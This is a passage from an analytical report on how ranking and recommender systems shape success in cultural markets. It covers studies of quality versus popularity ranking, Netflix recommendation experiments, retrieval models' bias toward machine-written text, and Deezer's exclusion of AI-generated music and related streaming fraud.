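However, the experiment's design favored quality ranking. The researchers estimated each story's quality from readers in all 16 worlds and used the same quality order in every world at any given moment. A shared list would make worlds more alike even if its order were wrong. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform has only one history to learn from. They also found no significant difference in unpredictability between quality ranking with counts and the two rules without counts, but calculated that they would have needed 16 to 50 worlds per rule to detect differences of the size they saw.

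Abeliuk's readers had ten stories to choose from, the same number of items as in the laboratory study of American hits from 1968, which found no significant effect of download counts. Epstein and colleagues explain that study's result with the two-step model. The students had time to hear every song, so they didn't need other people's choices to decide what to try, whereas Abeliuk's readers could open only one story. If this is right, social influence depends less on the size of the catalogue than on the fraction of it each person can try, and a flood of new items reduces that fraction even if people spend as long as before.

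### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that the platform already knows each item's quality. Van Hentenryck and colleagues argue that it can learn this quickly, and their simulations began with only ten trials per song. But the simulated songs ranged from pleasing almost no one to pleasing almost everyone, while the stories in Abeliuk's experiment pleased roughly 35% to 50% of their readers. In ten trials, an item that pleases 40% of people has a one-in-three chance of scoring at most 20% or at least 60%. Ten trials would therefore put such stories in nearly random order, and each item gets fewer trials as uploads multiply. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2023) models a market where quality is hidden and the ranking may depend on popularity. In that market, better items can fail to become more popular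 than worse ones.

Popularity may also distort estimates of quality. Hogg and Lerman's participants voted for 50% of the stories they opened when they saw no counts, and for 66% when they did. This contradicts Krumme's finding that counts affect only what people try. Abeliuk and colleagues found no such effect for any of their ten stories, but they had only about 40 readers per story under each rule, too few to exclude a rise of that size. If visible counts do affect judgement, a platform that measures quality by users' reactions is partly measuring popularity.

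The model also gives everyone the same taste. Suppose song A pleases six listeners in ten and song B pleases the other four. A has the higher average, so ranking by quality moves the market towards A alone, and four listeners in ten end up with a song they don't want. A personalised recommender system could rank songs separately for each group, but it would then have to learn each song's quality once per group.

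Even if everyone has the same tastes, the predictable market in the theorem is a monopoly. That is efficient if people want the single best item again and again, as the model assumes, but it is a strange ideal for music or books, because people want variety and every artist except one would lose their income. In Abeliuk's experiment, ranking by quality also led to more inequality than random order, though less than ranking by popularity.

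The experiment with AI-generated animals gives another reason to hesitate before removing all unpredictability. It included the comparison that Music Lab lacked: eight of its worlds listed the pictures by votes, and only four of those also displayed the vote counts and enlarged the leading pictures. Success was more unequal and less predictable in those four, so visible popularity had an effect beyond that of position. The other eight worlds spread the pictures across the screen in a cloud, which raised inequality nearly as much as visible popularity did but had no detectable effect on unpredictability.

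Epstein and colleagues think the diverse local trends arose because visible votes drew people away from the pet-like animals they would otherwise have tended to choose. Following the votes was also easier than scrolling through 60 pictures. The evidence is strongest in the list worlds, where visible votes made worlds differ more in which kinds of animals were popular, by all three statistical measures. In the cloud, people could scan all the pictures at once, which Epstein and colleagues suggest made familiar features catch the eye more easily.

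A quality ranking based on average reactions would probably have put the pet-like animals first in every world. That would make success more predictable, but it would also keep the eyeless sea creatures from becoming favorites, as they did in some worlds. Epstein and colleagues argue that such divergence between worlds is harmful when a crowd is estimating facts but can be valuable when it is choosing among cultural works, where there is no correct answer.

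## Netflix: whether better recommendations weaken the advantage of hits

In the ranking experiments that followed Music Lab, everyone in a market chose from the same items in much the same order. Netflix arranges its home page separately for each subscriber, so a title can come first for one and not appear for another. If a system predicts each person's tastes well, its recommendations can depend less on what most people like, so hits should lose some of their advantage.

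The best evidence that this happens comes from Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze its recommender system for one group at the start, while the other group received every improvement its engineers released during the experiment. These were routine changes, such as new model designs, different weights for plays and ratings, and better input data. None aimed to promote titles of a particular popularity. All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time.

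### What two months of updates changed

Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by how often subscribers played them during the experiment. They called the top 5% "superstars", the next 45% the "middle tail" and the bottom half the "long tail". The updates moved both recommendations and plays from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share barely changed.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each title's share and adds up the squares. A hundred equally popular titles give an HHI of 0.01, and two give 0.5. Squaring makes the largest shares count most, so the index mainly reflects what happens to hits.

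| Outcome | Change due to the updates |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

These effects are small, but they come from only two months of work on a system that engineers had been improving for twenty years. The rise in viewing also suggests that people wanted at least some of the added variety. However, the titles people started were no better matched to them on average. The share of plays that lasted 30 minutes and the share of played titles that people rated positively both fell slightly, perhaps because people tried extra titles that they would otherwise have skipped.

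Hits became less dominant, but people relied more on the recommender system to choose what to play. Aridor and colleagues say that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix. That figure seems to come from a 2015 article, and they count any title on the home page as a recommendation. A platform can therefore become less dominated by hits while its recommender system gains influence over which titles succeed.

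The experiment also can't show how much luck is involved, because Netflix has no separate worlds to compare like the eight in Music Lab. Aridor and colleagues admit that it may be hard to predict which titles will be in the middle group that benefits.

### Why a weak system falls back on hits

Dror Poleg, who discussed the study in a newsletter, describes popularity as a crutch for weaker algorithms. Aridor and colleagues give a mathematical version of this idea. Viewer $i$'s enjoyment of title $j$ is $\mu_j + \theta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is the title's general popularity and $\theta_{ij}$ is the viewer's personal taste for it. The system knows $\mu_j$ but has only a noisy signal of personal taste, $\eta_{ij}$. If personal tastes have a variance of 1, its best estimate is

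$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j}{1+\delta\lambda_j}.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the amount of data on the title, and $\delta$ is how well the technology learns from data. When either is close to zero, so is $w_j$, and the system ignores personal taste and ranks by popularity.

Suppose a hit has a popularity of 1, a drama 0 and an obscure documentary −1. The system has ten times as much data on the drama ($\lambda = 1$) as on the documentary ($\lambda = 0.1$). One viewer has a personal taste of 1.5 for the drama, and another has a taste of 2.5 for the documentary. Both would get an enjoyment of 1.5 from their favourite and only 1 from the hit. If the signals happen to be accurate, the scores are:

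| Technology $\delta$ | Hit, for either viewer | Drama, for the first viewer | Documentary, for the second viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.29 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.08 |

At first, the system recommends the hit to both viewers. When the technology is four times better, the system recommends the drama to the first viewer, but it keeps recommending the hit to the second until the technology is more than 40 times better. The experiment showed the same pattern, with moderately popular titles gaining and the least popular ones not. But it didn't test the explanation directly, because it didn't vary how much data the system had on each title.

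Two other studies support the idea that better recommendations weaken the advantage of hits. One, *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (Leung, Qi and Strumpf, 2026), found that entering Netflix's Top 10 list increases a title's viewing, but less so on devices with a long history of Netflix use. It suggests that personal recommendations replace the general ranking on those devices. Another possible explanation is that regular viewers know the catalogue better.

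In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the viewing of about two million American subscribers and simulated what would happen if Netflix replaced its current system. If everyone saw the same list of popular titles, the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day would fall by 12%, and the HHI, a measure of how concentrated viewing is, would rise by 42.5%. If Netflix returned to matrix factorisation, a classic method that scores titles using lists of numbers and that Netflix still used around 2015, the chance of watching would fall by 4% and the HHI would rise by 37.5%. The researchers did not tune the older method, so they may have overstated its weakness. But their model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

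They also asked why people watch recommended titles more. A viewer the system has picked for a recommendation is much more likely to watch the title than an average viewer who gets no recommendation. Only 7% of this difference comes from the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer. Another 51% arises because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch, and 42% because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation. Choosing the right viewers thus seems to matter far more than the effect of a recommendation on an average viewer. The difference in response was largest for moderately popular titles.

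### Earlier studies that found the opposite

In the 2000s, the writer Chris Anderson predicted that recommendations would lead people from hits to niche products. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2008), Fleder and Hosanagar argued that common recommender systems could instead lead people toward hits, because they can't recommend products that have hardly sold.

Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a group of similar customers. With probability $r$, a customer takes the system's recommendation, which is whichever product has sold more so far. Otherwise, the customer picks white with probability $p$. White's long-run market share is then $p(1-r)+r$ if it gets ahead for good and $p(1-r)$ if it falls behind for good. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, white ends up with 85% of sales in 73% of cases. In the other 27%, an early run of sales for black leads the system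 to keep recommending it, another case of cumulative advantage, and white ends up with only 35% even though most customers prefer it.

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated markets with 50 customers, 50 products and working recommendation algorithms. A standard system, which suggested what similar customers had bought most, raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81. Another version, which gave less weight to products that were popular with everyone, still raised it to 0.74, although the average customer bought a slightly wider range of products than before.

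Recommendations can broaden the range of things each person buys while concentrating sales across the market, because they may lead people to the same things. If ten people each buy a different book, every book has a tenth of sales. If a recommender system then leads all ten to buy the same eleventh book as well, each person has bought twice as many books, but that one title has half of all sales.

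*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) describes an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. In August 2013, the site randomly assigned its 1,138,238 visitors to see a panel of products that people with similar histories had viewed, a panel of products that such people had bought, or no panel. Both kinds of panel made sales significantly more concentrated, but individual shoppers' purchases did not become narrower. Niche products sold more, although popular ones gained more, so the niche products' market share fell.

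A shop can sell more of everything, but the time people have for music or video barely grows, so a song or video that gets a smaller share of attention is likely to have a smaller audience too.

These findings are compatible with the Netflix results because the studies made different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared a basic recommender system with none, while Netflix compared a very advanced system with a slightly older version of itself. Concentration could rise when a platform first introduces recommendations and fall as it improves them. The comparison also mattered in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, where a list of the five best-sellers gave a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so even the standard system made sales less concentrated if it replaced such a list.

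No experiment has compared today's Netflix with a version without recommendations. The closest substitute is Zielnicki's simulation of random recommendations, which lowered the HHI, a measure of concentration, by only 2.5%. This suggests that the current system adds little concentration, although random recommendations also reduced engagement by 16%.

Netflix also had more data on each title than the Canadian site had on each product. Visitors to the Canadian site looked at 82,290 products in two weeks but bought only 12,976 of them. Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in 2025 and records from millions of viewers.

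Finally, the studies used different measures. The earlier ones relied on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole catalogue. In Zielnicki's simulations, going back to recommending popular titles or to matrix factorisation raised the HHI by about 40% but changed the Gini coefficient by around 1% or less. Hits can therefore lose a good deal of their dominance without the catalogue as a whole becoming much more equal.

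### Accuracy and new tastes

All of these studies treat taste as something a system discovers. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model in which recommendations also shape taste (full version in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). In the model, people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, then eventually tire of it. Low engagement can therefore mean either that a song is bad or that listeners haven't heard enough of its style yet.

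A platform can make two mistakes. It may understand how tastes develop but judge results over weeks or months, when the benefits of recommending an unfamiliar style take years to appear. Or it may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that a platform that makes the second mistake eventually stops exploring altogether. It may alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without learning that people would enjoy the good one again after a break. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because people respond as predicted to the few things it shows them.

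In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error made listeners better off in the long run, because they took breaks from their favourites and could come to like unfamiliar styles. Too much error made them worse off, because the platform lost useful information about what they liked.

Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become America's best-selling music. Knight argues that an algorithm testing it on disco and funk fans would have recorded low engagement and dropped it. This is a thought experiment, but human gatekeepers did ignore the genre for years. Hip-hop survived because people could hear it elsewhere, so the danger to a new genre is greatest where one recommender system controls most of what people hear.

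No data from real listeners supports the model, but the Netflix experiment can't refute it either. Subscribers with the better system played a larger number of different titles, and the gains in engagement lasted or grew over the 60 days. That period is still far too short to show whether people would have come to love a style that the system never offered them.

Random recommendations may also help less when uploads multiply. Knight's listeners need to hear the same unfamiliar style several times. If a platform spreads its random recommendations over many more styles, each listener may hear most of them only once.

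### From a selected catalogue to open uploads

Netflix chooses the titles in its catalogue, including the least popular ones, while most uploads to YouTube or Spotify go through no such selection. Poleg suggests that the same experiment on YouTube might give different results.

The model shows one reason why. It assumes that each title's general popularity is already known and that only information about personal taste is missing. For a new upload from an unknown creator, both are missing. With no data, $\lambda_j$ is zero, and so is $w_j$, however good the technology becomes. A platform still needs a first source of data, such as trial exposure.

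The labels "middle" and "bottom" don't transfer well either. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, the middle group runs from about the 350th most popular title to the 3,500th. If the catalogue grew to 700,000 through uploads that nobody watched, all the original titles would be in the top 1% and count as superstars. Better recommendations might still help the same titles, but on an open platform these would be a small minority that had already found an audience.

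A better system could also learn from the content itself. Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their model that used human-written labels and facts such as cast and genre. It predicted the results of the randomised experiment somewhat less well than the version that learned from viewing, but did better when the researchers used less than about 30% of their users' data. Descriptions can therefore make up for some missing viewing data. Netflix can pay people to label a few thousand titles, but a platform with millions of uploads would have to leave most of that work to software.

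## Tests of whether ranking models favour machine-written text

Software that scores new uploads by their content might rate generated text above equally good human text. This would give generated items an early advantage, however many there are. Researchers call this "source bias". Most of the evidence comes from search, where they can compare human and generated versions of the same text.

A neural retrieval model, the kind of ranking model in most of these tests, turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It does this for a query $q$ and for each document $d$, then scores the match as

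$$s(q,d) = h(q)^{\top} h(d),$$

where $h$ stands for the conversion into numbers. This is the same multiplication that the classic recommender system uses, but the numbers come from the words and not from records of what people played. The model can therefore score a document that nobody has opened yet. A recommender system can do the same with a new item, using a person's history in place of the query.

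### Machine rewrites beside their originals

The first tests are dated, because they used models from 2023 or earlier. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact collection and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from the NQ320K collection without changing their meaning. They then mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran queries whose right answers they knew.

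Let $H$ be the percentage of queries for which the right passage came first in its human version, and $G$ the percentage for which the rewrite did. Dai and colleagues measured the preference as

$$\Delta = \frac{H-G}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H+G)} \times 100\%.$$

For a retrieval model called ANCE on the scientific abstracts, $H$ was 15.3 and $G$ was 24.7, so $\Delta$ was −47%. When ANCE ranked a correct answer first, that answer was the machine-written version about 62% of the time. All four neural models favoured the rewrites on both collections, with $\Delta$ between −7% and −52%. When the measure covered the top five results, the gap shrank to between −2% and −21%, which suggests that the original was often not far behind. But near the top of a list, a text can lose a lot of attention by ranking slightly lower.

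Search engines often use a second, slower model to reorder the first model's candidates, much as recommender systems do. Dai and colleagues tested two such models, and both also favoured the rewrites, by up to 67%. ChatGPT's rewrites of the abstracts had a similar advantage.

To check whether the rewrites were simply better than the originals, the researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged nearly all the pairs equally relevant and 86% to 90% equally well written. The sample was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but their ratings make a large difference in quality unlikely.

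Older ranking methods, which count matching words, mostly favoured the human versions. This may be due more to the test than to the methods, because people had also written the queries. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that such methods vary in which kind of text they favour, and that earlier research had not explored why.

The effect also appears outside text. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that models that match images to written queries rank AI-generated images higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference for AI-generated videos.

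### Predictable wording or training data

Dai and colleagues suspected that generated text suits these models because it is smoother. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict. For a text of $n$ words it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the language model gave to the $i$th word. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. The rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, and since neural retrieval models are themselves built on language models, they might find such text easier to match. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, developed this into a causal account in which retrieval models overrate predictable documents.

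Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation on individual pairs. They reattached a word-predicting component to each retrieval model and checked whether the version with the more predictable words, as measured by that component, also scored higher. It did so about half the time or less, which is no better than chance. The component came from the original language model, so it may have fitted the retrained retrieval models poorly, but the result still counts against a simple preference for predictable words.

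They also disputed that the bias is inherent. Earlier tests had used models already trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl trained the same models in different ways and measured the preference each time. Contriever, a retrieval model that first learns without any relevance labels, gave the clearest results:

| Contriever's training | $\Delta$ on SciFact | $\Delta$ on NQ320K |
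|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +20% | +18% |
| MS MARCO | −26% | −23% |
| Human texts from the same collection | −17% | +96% |
| Llama 2's rewrites of those texts | −57% | −50% |

The same model can thus favour either source, depending on its training. Results for the other three models were less consistent. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations of model and collection favoured rewrites, but in two of those seven the preference had been stronger before that training.

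A larger study supports the view that training plays a role. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets. Each of the five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards generated text. The generated rewrites in these datasets are often shorter than the originals, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference.

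They attribute the bias to a shortcut that models learn from the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly rarer, more specific words. Generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a model that learns to score this style highly also favours generated passages. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to the models' scores, since its correlation with them was at most 0.033 in absolute value, or about a thousandth of the variation. The shortcut must involve other features of style that nobody has fully identified.

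### Removing the preference

An invented example shows how the shortcut enters the score. Each text has two numbers, one for topic and one for style. Suppose a query is (1, 0.3), a human passage is (0.7, 0.1) and its machine rewrite is (0.7, 0.5). The passages match the query's topic equally well, but the human passage scores 0.73 and the rewrite scores 0.85. If the software deletes the style number, both score 0.70.

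Huang and colleagues did something similar with real vectors. They averaged the difference between generated and human versions over 1,100 pairs and removed that direction from every passage's vector. On five datasets, this cut the average preference by 90% in ANCE but by only a third to a half in four other models. It also reduced the preference in most tests with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, so the correction isn't specific to Llama 2.

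Another remedy changes the passages that a retrieval model learns to contrast with a relevant one. It uses passages that people marked as relevant to different queries, which have much the same style as the relevant passage. Compared with standard training, this cut the average preference for machine-written text by about three-quarters, but it also made the model less accurate.

The earliest correction, by Dai and colleagues, adds a penalty whenever a machine rewrite scores above its human original. It never penalises the reverse, so a heavy enough penalty makes the model favour human text. The choice of weight is partly a matter of policy, because a platform that wants people to keep writing may care who wrote a good answer even if searchers don't.

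### Language models as judges

Some services now ask a general language model to choose between items. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models favour machine-written text, using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the results from the public data. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

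The order of the two texts often decided the outcome. In the runs that recorded this, a typical model changed its answer on about 40% of items when the order was reversed. The experiment showed every pair in both orders, so this effect pulled the results towards 50% and probably hid some of the preference.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing. The extra preference was about 2 percentage points and not statistically significant, so the models all seem to favour generated prose in general. Text written to rank well with one model would then rank well with the others too. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the data are public. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.

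Later tests had similar results. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models favoured résumés they had written over equivalent human ones, and larger models did so more strongly. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models prefer generated summaries, especially when these share less wording with the human ones. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's scores for stories differed from human judgements on all 11 dimensions of creativity. On some dimensions it gave every generated story the same score, so it would be of little use for finding the best ones.

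A ranking model's preference for machine-written text is a mistake only if readers don't share it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that people don't always prefer human writing, particularly when they can't tell who wrote it. Authorship labels may also affect models. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three models who had written each source document and found that models can then favour documents attributed to humans.

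### Machine-written reviews

Generated text can also affect recommendations when it isn't the item being recommended, because many systems learn about hotels or products from customer reviews, which people increasingly write with AI. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) studied this in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, using 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, before such tools existed. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make two artificial versions of each review. For one, the model polished the guest's text. For the other, it worked only from the guest's ratings and facts about the hotel.

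The researchers then trained a recommender system to predict how many stars a guest would give a hotel, using earlier reviews by that guest and of that hotel. The last column gives the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones:

| Reviews in training | Reviews in testing | Error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.154 |
| Human | Human | 1.014 |
| Polished by AI | Polished by AI | 1.029 |
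| AI, from ratings and facts | AI, from ratings and facts | 1.052 |
| Human | AI, from ratings and facts | 1.011 |
| AI, from ratings and facts | Human | 1.041 |

Any reviews were better than none, but human reviews made the best training data, even for a system that later had to read generated ones. The generated reviews were more alike; the collection written only from ratings and facts contained about 18,000 different words, compared with about 193,000 in the human collection. Reviews written this way can't contain anything a guest noticed but didn't rate. They presumably still helped because they included detailed ratings and hotel facts that the system without reviews never received.

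This experiment measures accuracy, not whether a system favours generated items. It is relevant because platforms use reviews to assess items with few ratings. If generated reviews replace human ones, a platform gets less information from its reviews, even though it has more text.

### Retraining on the system's own results

A recommender system learns from behaviour that its own choices helped to produce, so a small initial preference for generated text could grow. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe how generated items enter first the pool of candidates, then people's click histories, and finally the data that train the next model. They found that this loop strengthens the preference and eventually makes recommendations worse.

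Some invented figures show how quickly this could happen. Suppose there are equal numbers of human and generated items, of equal quality, but the ranking gives the generated ones 55% of exposure. If people click on whatever they see and the next model treats total clicks as a measure of quality, each retraining multiplies the ratio of generated to human exposure by 55/45. The generated share is 73% after five rounds and 88% after ten.

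A system that measures clicks per showing would not compound the bias in this way, because extra showings alone would not improve an item's record. Google's slot for new content works roughly like this. But such a system must also correct for the position effect.

Corrections also need testing over many rounds of training. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers evaluate most corrections on a single round, and that in simulations some work at first but fail later.

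None of these experiments measured what a live platform shows its users. Platforms also learn from users' behaviour, so when listeners skip generated songs, those songs' scores should fall, even if a text model rates their descriptions highly. Source bias is therefore likely to matter most before an item has any plays, when the platform is choosing which items to try out on users.

Even there, the direct effect of the bias may be modest compared with that of volume. In the five retrieval models that Huang and colleagues tried to correct, generated versions took on average about 55% to 58% of the top five places, weighted by rank, when each competed with its human original. That is an advantage of up to about 1.4 to one. If generated uploads outnumbered human ones ten to one, a ranking that treated them all alike would give them ten times the exposure. These tests also compare rewrites with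 their human originals, so the machine started with content from a person. A song or story that a model generates from a one-line request has no such original, and its style could win it a higher score than its content deserves.

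## Deezer: keeping generated music out of recommendations

A platform can remove generated uploads from the list of candidates before its model ranks them, which keeps them from gaining an advantage without any correction to the model. Deezer, a French streaming service that uses a neural network to recommend new albums, has done this since 2025. It also publishes counts of the generated tracks it receives, which makes it one of the best-documented cases of the flood of AI-generated content.

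### From 10,000 tracks a day to 90,000

Deezer began scanning uploads for generated music in January 2025. It was then receiving about 10,000 fully generated tracks a day, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*, or roughly 10% of all uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The figures for April 2025 come from McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, and those for January 2026 from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The last column is simple arithmetic from the other two:

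| | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 |

The number of generated tracks grew ninefold while the number of other tracks hardly changed, so there is no sign here that musicians are uploading less. This is a crude test, though, because rounding could hide a change of several thousand tracks a day, the last column includes any generated tracks that Deezer missed, and musicians may keep uploading long after they stop earning.

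The June share is the least precise. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) specifies in its notes that generated music made up more than half of uploads on peak days, while The Next Web reports that share for the whole month. In October, generated uploads were still nearly 90,000 a day.

Deezer leaves every track it detects as AI-generated out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Since June 2025 it has also labelled these tracks for listeners, who can still find and play them. Deezer excluded over 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It tagged 13.4 million in 2025, and eight more months at the published daily rates would bring the total to only about 32 million. The rest may be older tracks that Deezer later detected in its catalogue.

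Excluding generated music from recommendations helps other new releases. Removing half of the uploads before any are recommended could double the trial exposure available for each of the rest. Listeners don't have to spend time identifying generated tracks, because Deezer's software does this by analysing the audio file.

In July 2026 Deezer went further and announced that it would delete generated tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months. Its exclusion of generated tracks from recommendations brings more of them under the second rule, because a track is much more likely to go six months without a play if Deezer never recommends it.

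In October, Deezer promised that by the end of the year it would add a switch to remove generated tracks, albums and the artists behind them from a user's search results. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in mid-November that the switch would arrive in December (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026). There was no report of a launch as of December 5, 2026. The switch would close off one of the main ways listeners can still come across generated music on Deezer.

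### What people play

Fully generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that bots or other schemes produced them to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, the remaining 15% are genuine listening, which is about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. That share could be higher, because Deezer gives 85% as a maximum.

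Uploads are a day's new music, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of old favourites. Generated music's share of streams could therefore fall well below its 50% share of uploads even if people wanted to hear it. New human artists would also look unpopular by this comparison. A fairer measure would be generated music's share of the plays that go to new releases, which Deezer's announcements don't include.

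A more serious problem is that Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks, which it gives as the reason for their small share of listening. We can't tell from the streaming figures whether people would ignore generated songs anyway or would play them if Deezer recommended them. Deezer could find out by recommending generated tracks to a random sample of listeners on the same terms as other new releases, then comparing skips, likes and repeat plays. It has not reported such a test, although in 2023 it ran live tests of its model for recommending new albums.

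The exclusion also affects the fraud rate. Suppose generated tracks get 85 fake plays and 15 real ones. If recommendations brought in another 85 real plays, the fraudulent share would fall from 85% to 46% with no change in the amount of fraud. Deezer concludes from its figure that people upload generated music mainly to commit fraud. This may be true, but the fraudulent share of streams can't establish why people upload the music, particularly when Deezer itself keeps the number of real plays down.

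The playlists of people who switch to Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without the exclusion. In June 2026, 43% of these people already had AI-generated tracks in their playlists (Deezer, 2026). By October the figure was nearly 57%, among more than 53,000 people (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

This sounds like a lot of generated music, but having at least one such track is a low bar. If each of $n$ saved tracks has a chance $p$ of being generated, independently of the others, the chance that a person has at least one is

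$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 300 saved tracks and a $p$ of 0.28%, this is already 57%, so the figure is compatible with generated songs making up well under 1% of what people save. False alarms probably explain little of it, because at the rate Deezer claims for its detector (fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks), they would affect at most 3% of people with 300 tracks. People who join Deezer may also differ from other listeners, for instance if its policy on generated music attracted them.

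A few generated acts have found large audiences elsewhere. The Velvet Sundown, a wholly generated band, passed 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify within weeks of its creation in June 2025, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that Xania Monet, an invented singer, reached the Billboard charts with songs that the poet Telisha Jones makes by putting her own words into the music generator Suno. These cases show that generated recordings can become popular, but there are too few of them to tell how the average one would do. The Velvet Sundown owed some of its fame to the controversy over whether it was real.

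### Fake plays and the royalty pool

Fraud pays because of how streaming services divide their money. Spotify, Apple Music and several others put the money for royalties into a shared pool and divide it by share of plays. (Subscription services for books can do the same with pages read.) If the pool is $R$ and artist $i$ has $s_i$ streams, the artist's music earns

$$R \cdot \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

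Suppose the pool is €1,000,000 and listeners play 100 million streams. An artist with 1 million streams earns €10,000. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake streams, the total rises to 102 million and the artist's payment falls by about €196, to €9,804, even though the artist has just as many listeners as before. The fraudster collects about €19,608.

Two million plays of one song by an unknown artist would look suspicious, but spread over 1,000 songs, they come to only 2,000 plays each. Fraudsters used to have trouble getting that many songs, but now they can generate them. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, generated hundreds of thousands of songs to spread out the plays and had thousands of fake accounts play them continuously, according to The Washington Times (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* puts the number of plays in the billions. In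 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million.

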